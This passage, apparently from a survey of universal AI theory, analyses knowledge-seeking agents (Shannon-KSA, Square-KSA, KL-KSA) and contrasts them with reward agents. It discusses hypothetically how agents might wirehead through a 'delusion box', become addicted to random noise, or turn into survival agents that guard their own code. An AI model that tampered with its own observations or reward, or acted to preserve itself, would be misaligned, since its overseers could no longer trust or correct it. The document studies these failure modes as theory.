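The agent has no reason to avoid some programs, such as one that swaps every 0 and 1. This program changes all the agent's observations, but the agent can still tell what the world returned, so it could leave the program running forever without losing anything. The argument applies only to programs that throw away information about the inner world, and these are the programs that make the box dangerous to the other three agents.

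Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states two further conditions. First, the agent must not already be able to predict the inner environment. If it can, it learns nothing by observing the world and loses nothing by using the box. In a deterministic world, the agent eventually approaches this state, because there is a limit to what it can learn. Second, the box must not be able to generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box with access to real randomness would attract the agent because it would be a source of noise.

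### Programs the agent cannot predict

Ring and Orseau's box runs ordinary deterministic code, which seems to meet Hibbard's second condition. But deterministic code can produce output that looks random. A pseudo-random generator, for example, is a short program that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. The ideal agent still knows every output in advance, because it wrote the program, chose the seed and has unlimited computing power.

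A real agent might be unable to predict the output of a pseudorandom generator. With the seed and enough time, it could do so by running the generator itself, but practical agents usually predict with a model learned from past observations. If the model looks only at the last few dozen observations, for instance, the output of a good generator will look like coin flips, even if the agent supplied the code. With eight-bit observations, Shannon-KSA would then collect close to 8 bits of utility at every step. The ceiling of K(μ) bits no longer applies, because it depends on the mixture including the true environment and on the agent being able to calculate the mixture's predictions. As the agent learns, the real world becomes more predictable but the generator doesn't, so the agent eventually has reason to prefer the generator.

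An agent with a better model could have the same problem if the box had more computing power than the agent. It could use the box to do a calculation that was too long for the agent to do itself. The result would be new to the agent and in a sense would be knowledge, but about mathematics rather than the inner world.

The designers could make the agent run each program before sending it to the box, and give it no utility for output it could have worked out this way. This would handle generators the agent has time to run, but not longer calculations. The agent would also have to recognise which of its actions amount to programming a box. In the real world, these could range from editing a file to pointing a camera at a screen.

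### Whether knowledge can be faked

In the 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser asked Orseau why this agent would not wirehead when the others would. Orseau answered that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it "already knows what it would introduce". He was not completely sure, but thought that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

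Orseau's reason doesn't hold for a bounded agent, since someone who writes a computer program often doesn't know what it will print. The claim is sound for an ideal agent in a deterministic world. In the same interview, Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, and that one could well consider its fascination with noise self-delusion.

The claim that no other utility function has the property is harder to assess. Hibbard's model-based utility functions and Mennen's utility over programs both aim to make faked observations worthless, and neither has knowledge as its goal. The advantage of −ρ(h) is that it needs only a prior, not a description of what the designers care about. But as Hibbard objected, the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and discount functions are very specialised, and they don't help designers who want an agent to do something other than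 learn. Hibbard later suggested −ρ(h) as a training goal, which an agent could follow until it had learned a good model and then replace with the goal its designers wanted.

Orseau also says in Muehlhauser's interview that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to jumping into a trap where its observations would be the same whatever it did. Inside the trap every remaining program makes the same prediction, so ρ(h) does not change. If the agent's goal were to predict all possible futures, which is a misreading, it could jump into the trap because it would then predict perfectly.

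An agent might still enter a trap for the information it would gain by entering. Suppose going through a door reveals 3 bits and ends all further learning, while staying outside reveals 1 bit per step for a long time. If the agent values each bit half as much as one learned a step earlier, staying outside is worth about 2 bits, so Shannon-KSA goes through the door. If it values each bit nine tenths as much as one learned a step earlier, staying outside is worth about 10 bits, so it stays outside.

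### Exploring without a cost

Orseau told Muehlhauser that for this agent "exploration is exploitation". Unlike a reward agent, it has nothing to do but explore. He added that this unites forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively towards a goal, two kinds of rationality that philosophers usually keep apart.

The two levers in the first section show the difference. The reward agent never tested the second lever, which it gave a 1/20 chance of working. Shannon-KSA gains nothing from pulling the known lever, since the result is certain. It expects to gain 0.29 bits from testing the second lever, so it does that straight away.

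A bad prior does less lasting damage for the same reason. The counterpart of AIXI's dogmatic prior would be one under which any departure from a certain policy probably leads to a place with nothing to learn. In a deterministic world, this prior would only delay exploration. The agent would eventually have nothing more to learn from following the policy, and even a small chance of learning something elsewhere would then be worth more.

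The agent no longer has to decide when to stop exploring, but it still has to choose between sources of knowledge. It may have to pass up one experiment to carry out another, and the door example shows that it can choose an experiment that ends its learning.

### A mortal agent with something to live for

Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can rewrite an agent's code, the reward agent turns into a survival agent but the knowledge-seeking agent does not.

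Ring and Orseau make the argument using a simpler related agent, a surprise-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 each time an observation differs from its prediction and 0 otherwise. This agent would be equivalent to a survival agent only if it were surprised exactly when its original code was running. Ring and Orseau assume that an agent with altered code receives a predictable 0 at every step, so only the original can be surprised. But the original code can also run while nothing surprising happens, so the agent has to keep finding things it didn't expect as well as survive.

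The knowledge-seeking agent still has reason to protect itself, since altered code might not choose its experiments well. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". With the utility −ρ(h), however, replacing the agent's code does not bring back the environments it has ruled out, so it keeps what it has gained and loses only what it would have gone on to learn. Once it has learned nearly everything within its reach, this utility function gives it almost no reason to stay alive, whereas a survival agent's motive never weakens.

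Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited of the four for building an artificial general intelligence because it resists self-delusion. They do not examine how its experiments might affect people.

### The optimality theorem and its horizon condition

Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal "for a class of horizon functions", which set how much weight the agent gives each future step, and repeated the claim in the 2014 journal version. Leike and Hutter describe the result as covering all deterministic computable environments. The agent's value, measured by its own utility, approaches the optimum. No reward agent can guarantee this across these environments under a computable discount function.

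A rough argument shows why a knowledge-seeker can succeed here. In a deterministic world μ, a Shannon-KSA with geometric discounting can get at most K(μ) bits from its observations over its whole life, so its surprises must fade. For any fixed number of steps ahead, the probability it assigns to what it will actually see approaches 1, so the entropy it expects from its own plan approaches zero.

The agent chose that plan because no other had higher expected entropy, so every other plan must now have almost none either. The agent is therefore nearly certain what each plan would show. It can't be nearly certain of something false, because in a deterministic world the weight of the true environment never falls, and the agent always gives the truth at least that much probability. So it eventually predicts correctly even the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never learn to do.

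The argument works only if the agent carries out the plan it prefers, which depends on the horizon. Under the original rule, which counts −ρ(h) only at a fixed distance in the future, the agent can put off learning for ever. Suppose that in the two-button example A has given a 0, and the agent counts its utility after two more presses. It can press B and then A, or A and then B. Both plans rule out the same weight by then, so they tie. If the agent settles ties in alphabetical order, it presses A. At the next step the deadline is one press later, the same two plans tie again and the agent presses A again, so it never presses B.

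An agent that knew the true environment would also put off pressing B, so comparing the two agents' actions would not reveal the problem. Exact ties may be rare among computable environments, but the example shows why such a theorem needs a condition on the horizon. Discounting solves the problem in this case. If the agent scores each observation as it arrives and values earlier bits more, it presses B at once.

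The theorem doesn't mean that the agent eventually identifies the true environment. If a button will change its behaviour at step one million, an agent at step 1,000 that looks 50 steps ahead cannot find out. An agent that has fallen into a trap may be optimal from then on only because nothing is left to learn there.

Leike and Hutter also worked out how far the agent is from being computable. For an agent with a finite horizon, they showed that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on a policy as close to the best one as desired, but it never signals that it has settled. For an exactly optimal policy, they could show only that the same method works if the program has access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. They doubt that this result can be improved.

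The optimality result for Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA depends on the world being deterministic. Without that assumption, there is no limit to the surprises the agent can collect, and a source of random noise can supply them forever.

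## Why a source of random noise attracts this agent

Shannon-KSA's expected utility is the entropy of the mixture's prediction. A prediction can be uncertain because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, or because the environment behaves randomly. Aslanides points out that both sources appear in the mixture, ξ(o) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o). A weight w(ν) between 0 and 1 means the agent is uncertain, and a probability ν(o) between 0 and 1 means the environment is noisy. The entropy of ξ combines the two, and the agent gets the same utility from either.

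### Splitting entropy into information and noise

A few lines of algebra separate them. The formulas leave out the history and the action to save space. The entropy of the mixture is

H(ξ) = −Σ ξ(o) · log₂ ξ(o), summed over all observations o.

Writing out the first ξ(o) as an average over environments gives

H(ξ) = −Σ w(ν) Σ ν(o) · log₂ ξ(o).

Since −log₂ ξ(o) equals log₂(ν(o)/ξ(o)) − log₂ ν(o), this becomes

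H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ) + Σ w(ν) · H(ν).

Here KL(ν, ξ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the environment's prediction ν from the mixture ξ, and H(ν) is the entropy of ν.

The first term is the expected information gain. Aslanides derives the same sum by taking the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs after an observation and averaging it over the possible observations. The two calculations agree by Bayes' rule, because observing o multiplies the weight of environment ν by ν(o)/ξ(o).

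The second term is the expected noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew its environment fully, averaged over the environments it considers possible. In a deterministic environment every ν(o) is 0 or 1, so H(ν) is zero and all of Shannon-KSA's utility is information. In a stochastic class the agent also gets utility from the second term, although it learns nothing from it.

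In the first section's two-button example, after A has returned a 0, pressing B has an entropy of 0.77 bits. Of these, 0.68 are information and 0.09 are noise, because the agent gives the coin-flip environment a probability of 1/11. If the agent presses A again and sees a 1, only the coin flip fits both results, so the agent knows its environment completely. Every further press then has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it noise.

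Square-KSA's expected utility splits in a similar way:

−Σ ξ(o)² = Σ w(ν) Σ (ν(o) − ξ(o))² − Σ w(ν) Σ ν(o)².

The first term measures how much the environments disagree with the mixture. The second term is −1 when every environment is deterministic and closer to 0 when they are noisy, so noise raises this agent's utility too.

### Ten steps with a random tile

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with eight rooms, and an object is equally likely to be in any one of them. A detector shows whether the object is to the left or right of any point the agent chooses, so three readings are enough to find it. The corridor also has a tile that shows one of 16 symbols at every step, chosen uniformly at random. The agent already knows how the tile works. At each step, the agent can either take a detector reading or look at the tile.

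A look at the tile has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and Square-KSA values it at −1/16. Each of the first three detector readings has an entropy of 1 bit, and Square-KSA values it at −1/2. Later readings are predictable, so Shannon-KSA values them at 0 bits and Square-KSA values them at −1.

| How the agent spends ten steps | Shannon-KSA | Square-KSA | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile only | 40 bits | −0.625 | 0 bits |
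| Detector only | 3 bits | −8.5 | 3 bits |
| Three detector readings, then the tile | 31 bits | −1.94 | 3 bits |

Both entropy-seeking agents rank the first plan highest and never look for the object, although finding it would take only three steps. An information-seeking agent, whose utility is shown in the last column, would rank that plan lowest.

Each detector reading replaces a look at the tile, so Shannon-KSA gets 3 fewer bits. Neither a longer life nor discounting changes this. If each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, watching the tile forever is worth 40 bits, and finding the object first is worth about 32. Leike notes that the entropy-seeking value may not converge over an infinite horizon without discounting. This happens with the tile because it supplies 4 bits at every step forever.

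The agent would look for the object if it were a better source of noise. Suppose the object is a second tile with 256 symbols, which the agent can watch after finding it. Three detector readings and seven looks at the new tile are worth 3 + 7 · 8 = 59 bits, so Shannon-KSA now explores the corridor.

Aslanides observes that a noise source with enough equally likely outputs will outweigh the utility of exploring everything else. A weaker source takes longer to attract the agent. Shannon-KSA would prefer a detector reading with 1 bit of entropy to a flip of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, which has only 0.08 bits. But if the rest of the world is deterministic, it can supply only a finite number of bits. Once the agent has learned most of what is within its reach, the coin becomes the best remaining source of information.

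Square-KSA prefers a fair coin to anything predictable, because the coin has a utility of −0.5 per flip and anything predictable has a utility of −1. The agent's utility never rises above 0, but this doesn't remove its preference for noise. It only limits the appeal of very rich noise, since replacing a 16-symbol tile with a 256-symbol one raises the utility of each look by less than 0.06.

The agent's attraction to noise comes from its utility function, so better knowledge of the world would not remove it. An agent that planned with the true environment's probabilities but computed its utility with the mixture would also expect 4 bits from every look at the tile. Learning makes the problem worse, because the rest of the corridor becomes less surprising while the tile stays just as surprising.

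### The detuned television

In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau said that the 2011 agent can mistake noise for information and become addicted to it. The agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever." If each of a screen's 10,000 pixels is black or white at random, every frame is worth 10,000 bits to Shannon-KSA, which few experiments could match.

The self-delusion that Orseau conceded here differs from the reward agent's use of a delusion box. The static comes from the world, and the agent doesn't have to rewrite any of its observations. It doesn't have to believe anything false either, because its mixture can give each possible frame exactly the right probability. The agent could also walk away from the television at any time and go on learning.

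An agent watching random noise fills its observations with something unrelated to the rest of the world, gets as much utility as it could get anywhere, and has no reason to look elsewhere. It may also create this situation itself. If a television is showing a programme that the agent can partly predict, pulling out the aerial raises the agent's utility. If a delusion box has access to a random source, the agent can replace its real observations with static, which is self-delusion in the full sense.

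Ring and Orseau's argument that their agent would avoid the box assumes that the box's output is fixed, so it doesn't cover random output. Each new random symbol rules out some deterministic environments, because the output differs from one environment to another.

### The same failure with the first utility function

The original utility, −ρ(h), has no noise term because Ring and Orseau's agent considers only deterministic programs, but noise still attracts the agent. Suppose the world contains a fair coin. Some of the programs that fit the history predict heads on the next flip and others predict tails, so each flip eliminates about half of the remaining weight.

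There are 2ⁿ possible results of n coin flips, and each program is consistent with at most one of them. The total weight of the programs consistent with a result, summed over all results, is therefore at most 1. A fair coin makes the results equally likely, so the programs still consistent after n flips have an average total weight of at most 2^(−n), whatever the prior.

If the whole world is a ten-bit program, ρ(h) can never fall below 2^(−10), so the utility can't rise above about −0.001. Flipping a coin raises the utility to that level after ten flips on average, and further flips keep raising it towards 0. In the corridor, if the 16 symbols are equally likely at every step, ten looks at the tile bring the utility to about −0.000000000001, while finding the object and stopping there leaves it at −0.125.

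The gain from each coin flip shrinks quickly, from about 0.5 for the first to about 0.001 for the tenth. But the agent only compares plans with each other, so even a tiny gain is enough for it to choose the coin when no other plan offers more.

With a coin, the agent keeps ruling out programs without getting closer to a true one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that no program can produce an infinite random sequence, under the standard definition of randomness. At every step some programs fit the flips so far, but each will eventually make a wrong prediction, so ρ(h) tends to zero.

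### Whether random bits are knowledge

One could defend the agent's attraction to noise on its own terms. If every possible world is deterministic, each world fixes all its coin flips in advance. When the agent sees a flip, it can rule out every world in which the coin landed the other way, so it gains one bit of information about which world it is in.

The mathematics partly supports this defence. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes noisy environments as "just mixtures of deterministic environments", so AIXI's class includes them automatically. According to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), a mixture of deterministic computable sequences is as rich as one that also includes the probabilistic ones, up to a constant factor. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proved that the two constructions define exactly the same set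 of priors.

Their proof starts with a universal computer that reads a tape of random bits. The first few bits select a machine, which uses the remaining bits as its input. The computer is deterministic once the whole tape is fixed. Grouping all the tapes that begin with the same few bits produces a stochastic environment, whose randomness comes from the rest of the tape. A fair coin, for instance, is a machine that copies its input to its output. Leike gives the corresponding sum over programs for environments that respond to actions.

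The two descriptions can therefore produce the same mixture. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA compute their utility from the mixture alone, so they would behave identically under either description. Information gain also depends on what counts as a separate environment. Ten looks at the tile give 40 bits of information if each possible sequence of symbols belongs to a different environment, but none if "a tile that shows random symbols" is a single environment.

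The bits gained from coin flips aren't necessarily useful, even if we call them knowledge. Knowing which room contains the object lets the agent predict every later detector reading, but seeing ten coin flips doesn't help it predict the eleventh or anything else in the corridor. The flips would be worth remembering if there were a record of them in the world, such as a printed list in one of the rooms, because the agent could then predict the list's contents. But neither entropy nor −ρ(h) depends on whether such a list exists.

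The defence also fails if the agent's class of environments includes a random coin. The coin has a short description, whereas a deterministic program has to store the particular results of the flips. As flips accumulate, the deterministic programs lose almost all their weight relative to the coin. Shannon-KSA becomes nearly certain that the flips are noise, but it still gains one bit of information from each.

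The agent may also learn something from the tile at first. Suppose the tile is equally likely to use all 16 symbols or only a known set of eight. The first look has an entropy of 3.81 bits, of which 3.5 are noise and 0.31 are information about which kind of tile it is. With further looks, the agent can expect to gain at most 1 bit of this information in total. An agent that ignored every unpredictable source from the start would miss this information.

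### Randomness, pseudo-randomness, chaos and complexity

How long an unpredictable source attracts an agent depends on why the agent can't predict it and how much computing power the agent has.

True randomness attracts every entropy-seeking agent indefinitely. Finzi and colleagues use the mathematician Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness. A sequence is random if there is some constant c such that, for every n, the shortest program for its first n bits has at least n − c bits. No amount of computing power makes such a sequence predictable. The binary digits of π/4 may look just as irregular, but a short program computes all of them. An ideal agent would soon give that program most of the weight and then gain little information from further digits.

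Finzi and colleagues give the cryptographic definition of a pseudorandom generator, which requires that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and much of cryptography depends on their existence.

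Suppose the corridor's tile runs a generator with an unknown 128-bit seed. An ideal agent that knows the generator's code tests all the seeds at once. Each symbol rules out about fifteen sixteenths of the remaining wrong seeds, so after a little over 32 symbols the agent knows the seed and has collected 128 bits. Later symbols give it no new information. A computer that tested a trillion seeds a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, so for an agent with realistic computing power, this tile is effectively random.

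Chaotic systems follow exact laws but magnify small differences. For example, a device might hold a number between 0 and 1. At each step it shows a 1 if the number is at least one half and a 0 otherwise, then doubles the number and drops the whole-number part. The device therefore shows the binary digits of the starting number in order. If that number is π/4, an ideal agent can learn to predict the digits, but if it is random, every step reveals a new random digit, even though the agent knows the deterministic rule.

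For a bounded agent, most chaotic systems are partly predictable. An agent that knows the starting number to 20 binary digits can predict only 20 steps of this device. Finzi and colleagues point out that a limited observer can still learn the probabilities of a chaotic system's states even when it can't predict their exact sequence. This learning would reduce the surprise to a certain level, where it would stay, so a bounded Shannon-KSA could keep watching after it had learned everything it could.

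Ideally, a knowledge-seeking agent would study worlds that are complex but lawful. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for cells on a grid produce objects that move and interact. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the grid exactly, so it only has to learn the rules and the starting pattern. An observer with limited computing power has more to learn, because it needs to recognise the kinds of objects and how they behave. As it learns, its predictions improve and its surprise falls.

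A bounded entropy-seeking agent therefore gets less and less utility from the Game of Life, and tends to end up at whatever source it is worst at learning. It can't prove that the source is random, because no general method can show that a long string has no short program. But it gets its utility from failing to predict, and would get less if it found a pattern, so the possibility of finding one doesn't justify its continued search.

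### When the end of the world counts as information

In Leike and Hutter's example from the previous section, Shannon-KSA prefers an uninformative action worth 0.5 bits to an informative one worth 0.432 bits. The agent already knows that the uninformative action can only return a 0, so the only possible surprise is that the environment continues.

The identity makes the mistake clearer if "the environment ends" counts as a third possible observation.

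| Action | Information | Noise | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, ends the environment 9 times in 10 | 0.1 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.569 bits |
| Uninformative, ends the environment 5 times in 10 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Whether the environment ends is a random event with the same probability in both environments, so it gives no evidence about which one is real. It is another source of noise, and the uninformative action is the noisier one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as an estimate of the agent's chance of dying. On that interpretation, this agent would take a 50 per cent risk of death because surviving would be a surprise. The example covers only the next observation. An agent with a longer horizon would also lose its later utility if the environment ended, which might deter it.

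A mixture over all programs cannot entirely avoid the problem. Wood and colleagues prove that after any sequence of n bits, the proportion of the weight belonging to programs that stop there is at least c · 2^(−K(n)), where c is a positive constant, because for every program that continues, there is a slightly longer one that runs it and stops after n bits. This lower bound becomes small for large n, and when only one observation is possible, the false reward never exceeds 0.53 bits per step. Leike and Hutter chose much larger chances of ending than the lower bound requires, so their example shows that the flaw exists but not that it would often matter.

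The rescaling that cures the problem is called normalisation:

ξ_norm(o | h, a) = ξ(o | h, a) / Σ ξ(o′ | h, a), summed over all observations o′.

Normalising keeps the ratios between the probabilities. Leike and Hutter note that it never lowers the probability of any sequence, so the new mixture predicts just as well as the old one. A program that keeps revising its answer can still approach the new probabilities, as it could the old ones.

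Normalisation does not make ordinary noise less attractive to the agent. The probabilities of the tile's 16 symbols already add up to 1, so each look still gives the agent 4 bits.

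## 2013: rewarding information about the environment instead of surprise

Even with normalisation, Shannon-KSA stays in front of the random tile because its utility still includes noise. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that gets no utility from noise, called KL-KSA after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its utility is the amount by which an observation changes its beliefs about which environment is the true one, so it seeks information rather than entropy.

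The definition works for any countable class of stochastic environments, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Orseau and colleagues were most interested in the class of all stochastic computable environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's.

### Measuring a change of belief

After an observation o, the agent compares its new weights with its old ones. The information gain is the divergence of the new from the old:

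IG(o) = Σ w(ν | hao) · log₂ [w(ν | hao) / w(ν | h)], summed over all environments ν.

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of a theory that gives a red light a probability of 0.1, and 10 per cent sure of a rival theory that gives it 0.9. If the light is red, each theory ends up with a weight of 0.5, and the information gain is 0.74 bits. If the light is green, the favoured theory's weight rises to about 0.99, and the gain is about 0.10 bits. The agent thinks red has a probability of 0.18, so it expects to gain 0.21 bits by looking.

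The red light makes the agent less certain, raising the entropy of its beliefs from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. An agent whose utility was the drop in entropy would count this as a loss. KL-KSA counts it as a gain because the agent has learned that its confidence was misplaced. The two measures have the same expected value, 0.21 bits in this example, so both agents would make the same plans. But the divergence is never negative, which makes the proofs easier.

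KL-KSA plans in the same way as AIXI:

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [IG(o) + γ · V(hao)], summed over all observations o.

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter use a version without γ that counts all gains equally up to a final step m. In both versions the agent looks ahead, so it will walk down an empty passage if there is enough to learn at the end.

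### From changed beliefs to disagreeing predictions

The information gain depends on weights the agent will have only after the observation. A short derivation turns its expected value into something the agent can calculate beforehand. Leaving out the history and the action, the expected gain is

Σ ξ(o) Σ w(ν | o) · log₂ [w(ν | o) / w(ν)],

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over environments. Bayes' rule says that

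w(ν | o) = w(ν) · ν(o) / ξ(o).

Dividing both sides by w(ν) shows that the ratio inside the logarithm is ν(o)/ξ(o). Multiplying both sides by ξ(o) shows that ξ(o) · w(ν | o) equals w(ν) · ν(o). With both substitutions, the expected gain becomes

Σ Σ w(ν) · ν(o) · log₂ [ν(o) / ξ(o)].

Summing over the observations first gives the divergence of each environment's prediction from the mixture's. The whole expression is the information term in Shannon-KSA's utility, without the noise term:

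Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ), summed over all environments ν.

The weights are the ones the agent holds before it looks. In the example, the favoured theory diverges from the mixture by 0.036 bits and its rival by 1.786 bits. Weighting these divergences by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.21 bits again.

So an experiment is worth doing when the environments that the agent considers plausible predict different results. The same identity holds for plans of several steps, where the information an agent expects from a plan equals the expected error of the mixture's predictions over those steps. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this version and credits a proof in the 2013 paper.

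The principle of choosing actions by their expected information gain is much older than universal agents. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) attributes it to the statistician Dennis Lindley, in 1956. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces knowledge-seeking agents to work by Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1995. According to *Editors' Introduction* (Jain, Munos and colleagues, 2013), these three used information gain as a reward for exploring random environments in which the latest state determines the probabilities of what comes next. Their setting was frequentist, so it had no prior over environments. In 2011 Yi Sun, Faustino Gomez and Schmidhuber planned ahead for information gain in a Bayesian setting. Orseau and colleagues extended the idea to every computable stochastic environment, including those where what comes next depends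 on the whole history.

### Noise the agent knows and noise it has to learn

KL-KSA assigns no value to the corridor's random tile, because every environment it considers gives the same probabilities for what the tile will show. It would also have no reason to use a delusion box to replace its observations with static from a known random source.

Suppose instead that the coin's bias is unknown, and its probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip, which is 1 bit of entropy. An agent that knew the bias would still face an average of 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, of entropy over all possible biases. The remaining 0.28 bits are information about the bias.

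The second flip is worth 0.20 bits on average and the third 0.15. For large n, the nth flip is worth about 0.72/n bits, because the typical error in the agent's estimate of the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the information in a flip is proportional to the square of that error.

| Source | Shannon-KSA, first try | KL-KSA, first try | Shannon-KSA, after 100 tries | KL-KSA, after 100 tries |
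|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile with 16 equally likely symbols | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin of unknown bias | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Detector in the corridor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

From a thousand flips of the coin, Shannon-KSA expects to collect about 726 bits, while KL-KSA expects about 4.4. If another experiment yields a steady 0.01 bits per step, KL-KSA switches to it after about 70 flips.

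The agent doesn't have to be told which sources are noisy. Suppose the tile is equally likely to be truly random or to run a pseudorandom generator with an unknown 128-bit seed, and that each seed gives a different sequence of 32 symbols. Each of the first 32 looks is worth 2 bits to KL-KSA, because half of its weight is on seeds that predict different next symbols. After 32 looks, only one seed fits. A few more symbols either confirm that seed or rule it out, and the agent then has nothing left to learn from the tile. An agent that couldn't search through the seeds would need another way to estimate what the looks were worth.

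KL-KSA also makes the right choice in Leike and Hutter's example of environments that may end, because it assigns value only to the informative action.

Orseau and colleagues report that the agent behaved as expected in a variety of toy experiments. Jain and colleagues also describe it as resistant to noise. Such experiments have to use small classes of environments because nobody can compute the universal mixture. They can confirm that the definition rewards the intended behaviour, but a practical agent would also need a good approximation of its own uncertainty.

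### Predicting the results of actions not taken

The main theorem in the 2013 paper is that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is not guaranteed for AIXI.

The argument for Shannon-KSA relied on its surprises running out in a deterministic world. In a stochastic world surprises continue, but the information left to gain still runs out. The total information that KL-KSA expects to gain over its life is at most the entropy of its prior, since it can't remove more uncertainty than it started with. If that entropy is finite, there can't be infinitely many large gains, so the discounted gain the agent expects from its own plan tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment to which the prior gives some weight. As with Shannon-KSA, the expected gain from every other plan must then be close to zero too.

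The next step connects these expectations to the true environment, μ. The expected gain from a plan is a weighted sum of divergences, none of them negative, and μ contributes one of them. The gain is therefore at least

w(μ | h) · (the divergence of μ's predictions from the mixture's under that plan).

If the gain tends to zero, the divergence must too, unless w(μ | h) tends to zero. In a stochastic world, a run of unlucky observations can lower this weight, but the chance that it ever drops to a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand. With probability 1, the weight stays above some positive number forever. The mixture's predictions therefore approach the true probabilities for every plan, including plans the agent never carries out.

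For example, suppose the best plan offers 0.001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 0.1. The agent's predictions under any plan can then diverge from the truth by at most 0.01 bits. A standard inequality implies that the agent's probability for any event along a plan is wrong by at most about six percentage points. With discounting, the bound is looser for events further ahead.

Orseau and colleagues say that KL-KSA "learns the true environment" only in the sense that it learns to predict what its actions would do. If two environments would give the same observations whatever the agent did, their relative weights stay the same. Environments that differ only in the distant future can also remain plausible, because discounting makes information about the difference nearly worthless for now.

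### Optimality in deterministic and stochastic worlds

Leike and Hutter say that KL-KSA, like Shannon-KSA, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The two agents have the same goal in that class, so a theorem about one also applies to the other, though KL-KSA doesn't require the environment to be deterministic.

A plan's value in the true environment μ is the discounted information the agent would gain on average by following it if μ generated the observations. Because information gain is never negative, this value multiplied by μ's current weight can't exceed the information the agent expects to gain under the mixture. That expected gain tends to zero for every plan, but μ's weight doesn't, so the value of every plan in μ must tend to zero. The difference in value between KL-KSA and an agent that knew μ and chose the most informative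 actions therefore also tends to zero.

The result therefore covers any countable class of stochastic environments if the true environment is in the class, the prior's entropy is finite and the discounting is geometric. Geometric discounting rules out moving deadlines, which can make an agent put off learning forever.

The optimality theorem is less impressive than it may sound. KL-KSA becomes optimal because the optimum falls to zero, when no agent in its position could learn much more in the near future. The prediction theorem is more informative, although it only covers actions still open to the agent.

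### Traps

Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have nothing left to learn.

Noise could lead the earlier agents into a trap. Suppose the random tile is in a room whose door locks permanently behind the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, Shannon-KSA values remaining in that room at 40 bits, so it enters unless it can find something even noisier. KL-KSA values the room at 0 bits, so it stays out if there is anything to learn outside.

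The result doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a trap it has no reason to suspect, since its values depend on its beliefs. It also doesn't rule out that an agent with steep discounting will enter a trap for the information it gains on the way in.

### A prior with too much to learn

Jain and colleagues write in their summary that the agent has several nice properties "if it exists". It may not exist if it counts all future information equally, without discounting or a last step.

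The agent can then expect to gain information up to the entropy of its prior, which is at most 1.75 bits for the four environments in the first section's table. The expected gain has no limit under the universal prior. A deterministic environment μ can supply at most K(μ) bits, which is finite, but the average of K(μ) under that prior is infinite.

To see why, take for each whole number n ≥ 2 an environment that displays n and then stays blank. A program can encode n in roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so this environment's weight is at least a fixed fraction of 1/(n · (log₂ n)²). It contributes weight · log₂(1/weight) to the entropy, which is at least a fixed fraction of 1/(n · log₂ n). The sum of these terms over all n is infinite.

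An agent that expects infinite information from two different plans can't rank one above the other. It might rate exploring now the same as wasting a thousand steps before it starts.

The sum grows so slowly, though, that the terms 1/(n · log₂ n) for all n up to 10^100 add up to only about 4.3. The infinity comes from environments so complex that no physical agent could tell them apart. A small change to the prior makes the entropy finite, such as dividing each weight 2^(−K(ν)) by K(ν)² and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

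Every computable environment still has a positive weight under this prior, and simple ones still have more than complex ones. But complex environments start with less weight than before, so the agent may need somewhat more evidence before it believes in one. The weight of an environment with a 100-bit description falls by a further factor of 10,000, equivalent to about 13 extra bits, and the weight of one with a 1,000-bit description falls by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits.

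Discounting also keeps the value finite, without changing the prior. If there are N possible observations, the expected gain at each step is at most log₂ N bits, so the discounted total is bounded. The limit results above still hold with discounting, even when the prior has infinite entropy, but they need a longer proof.

Finite entropy alone doesn't ensure that a best policy exists. Without discounting, the agent may always do better by waiting one more step, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example. Discounting solves this problem too, because the gain from waiting eventually becomes smaller than the loss from delay.

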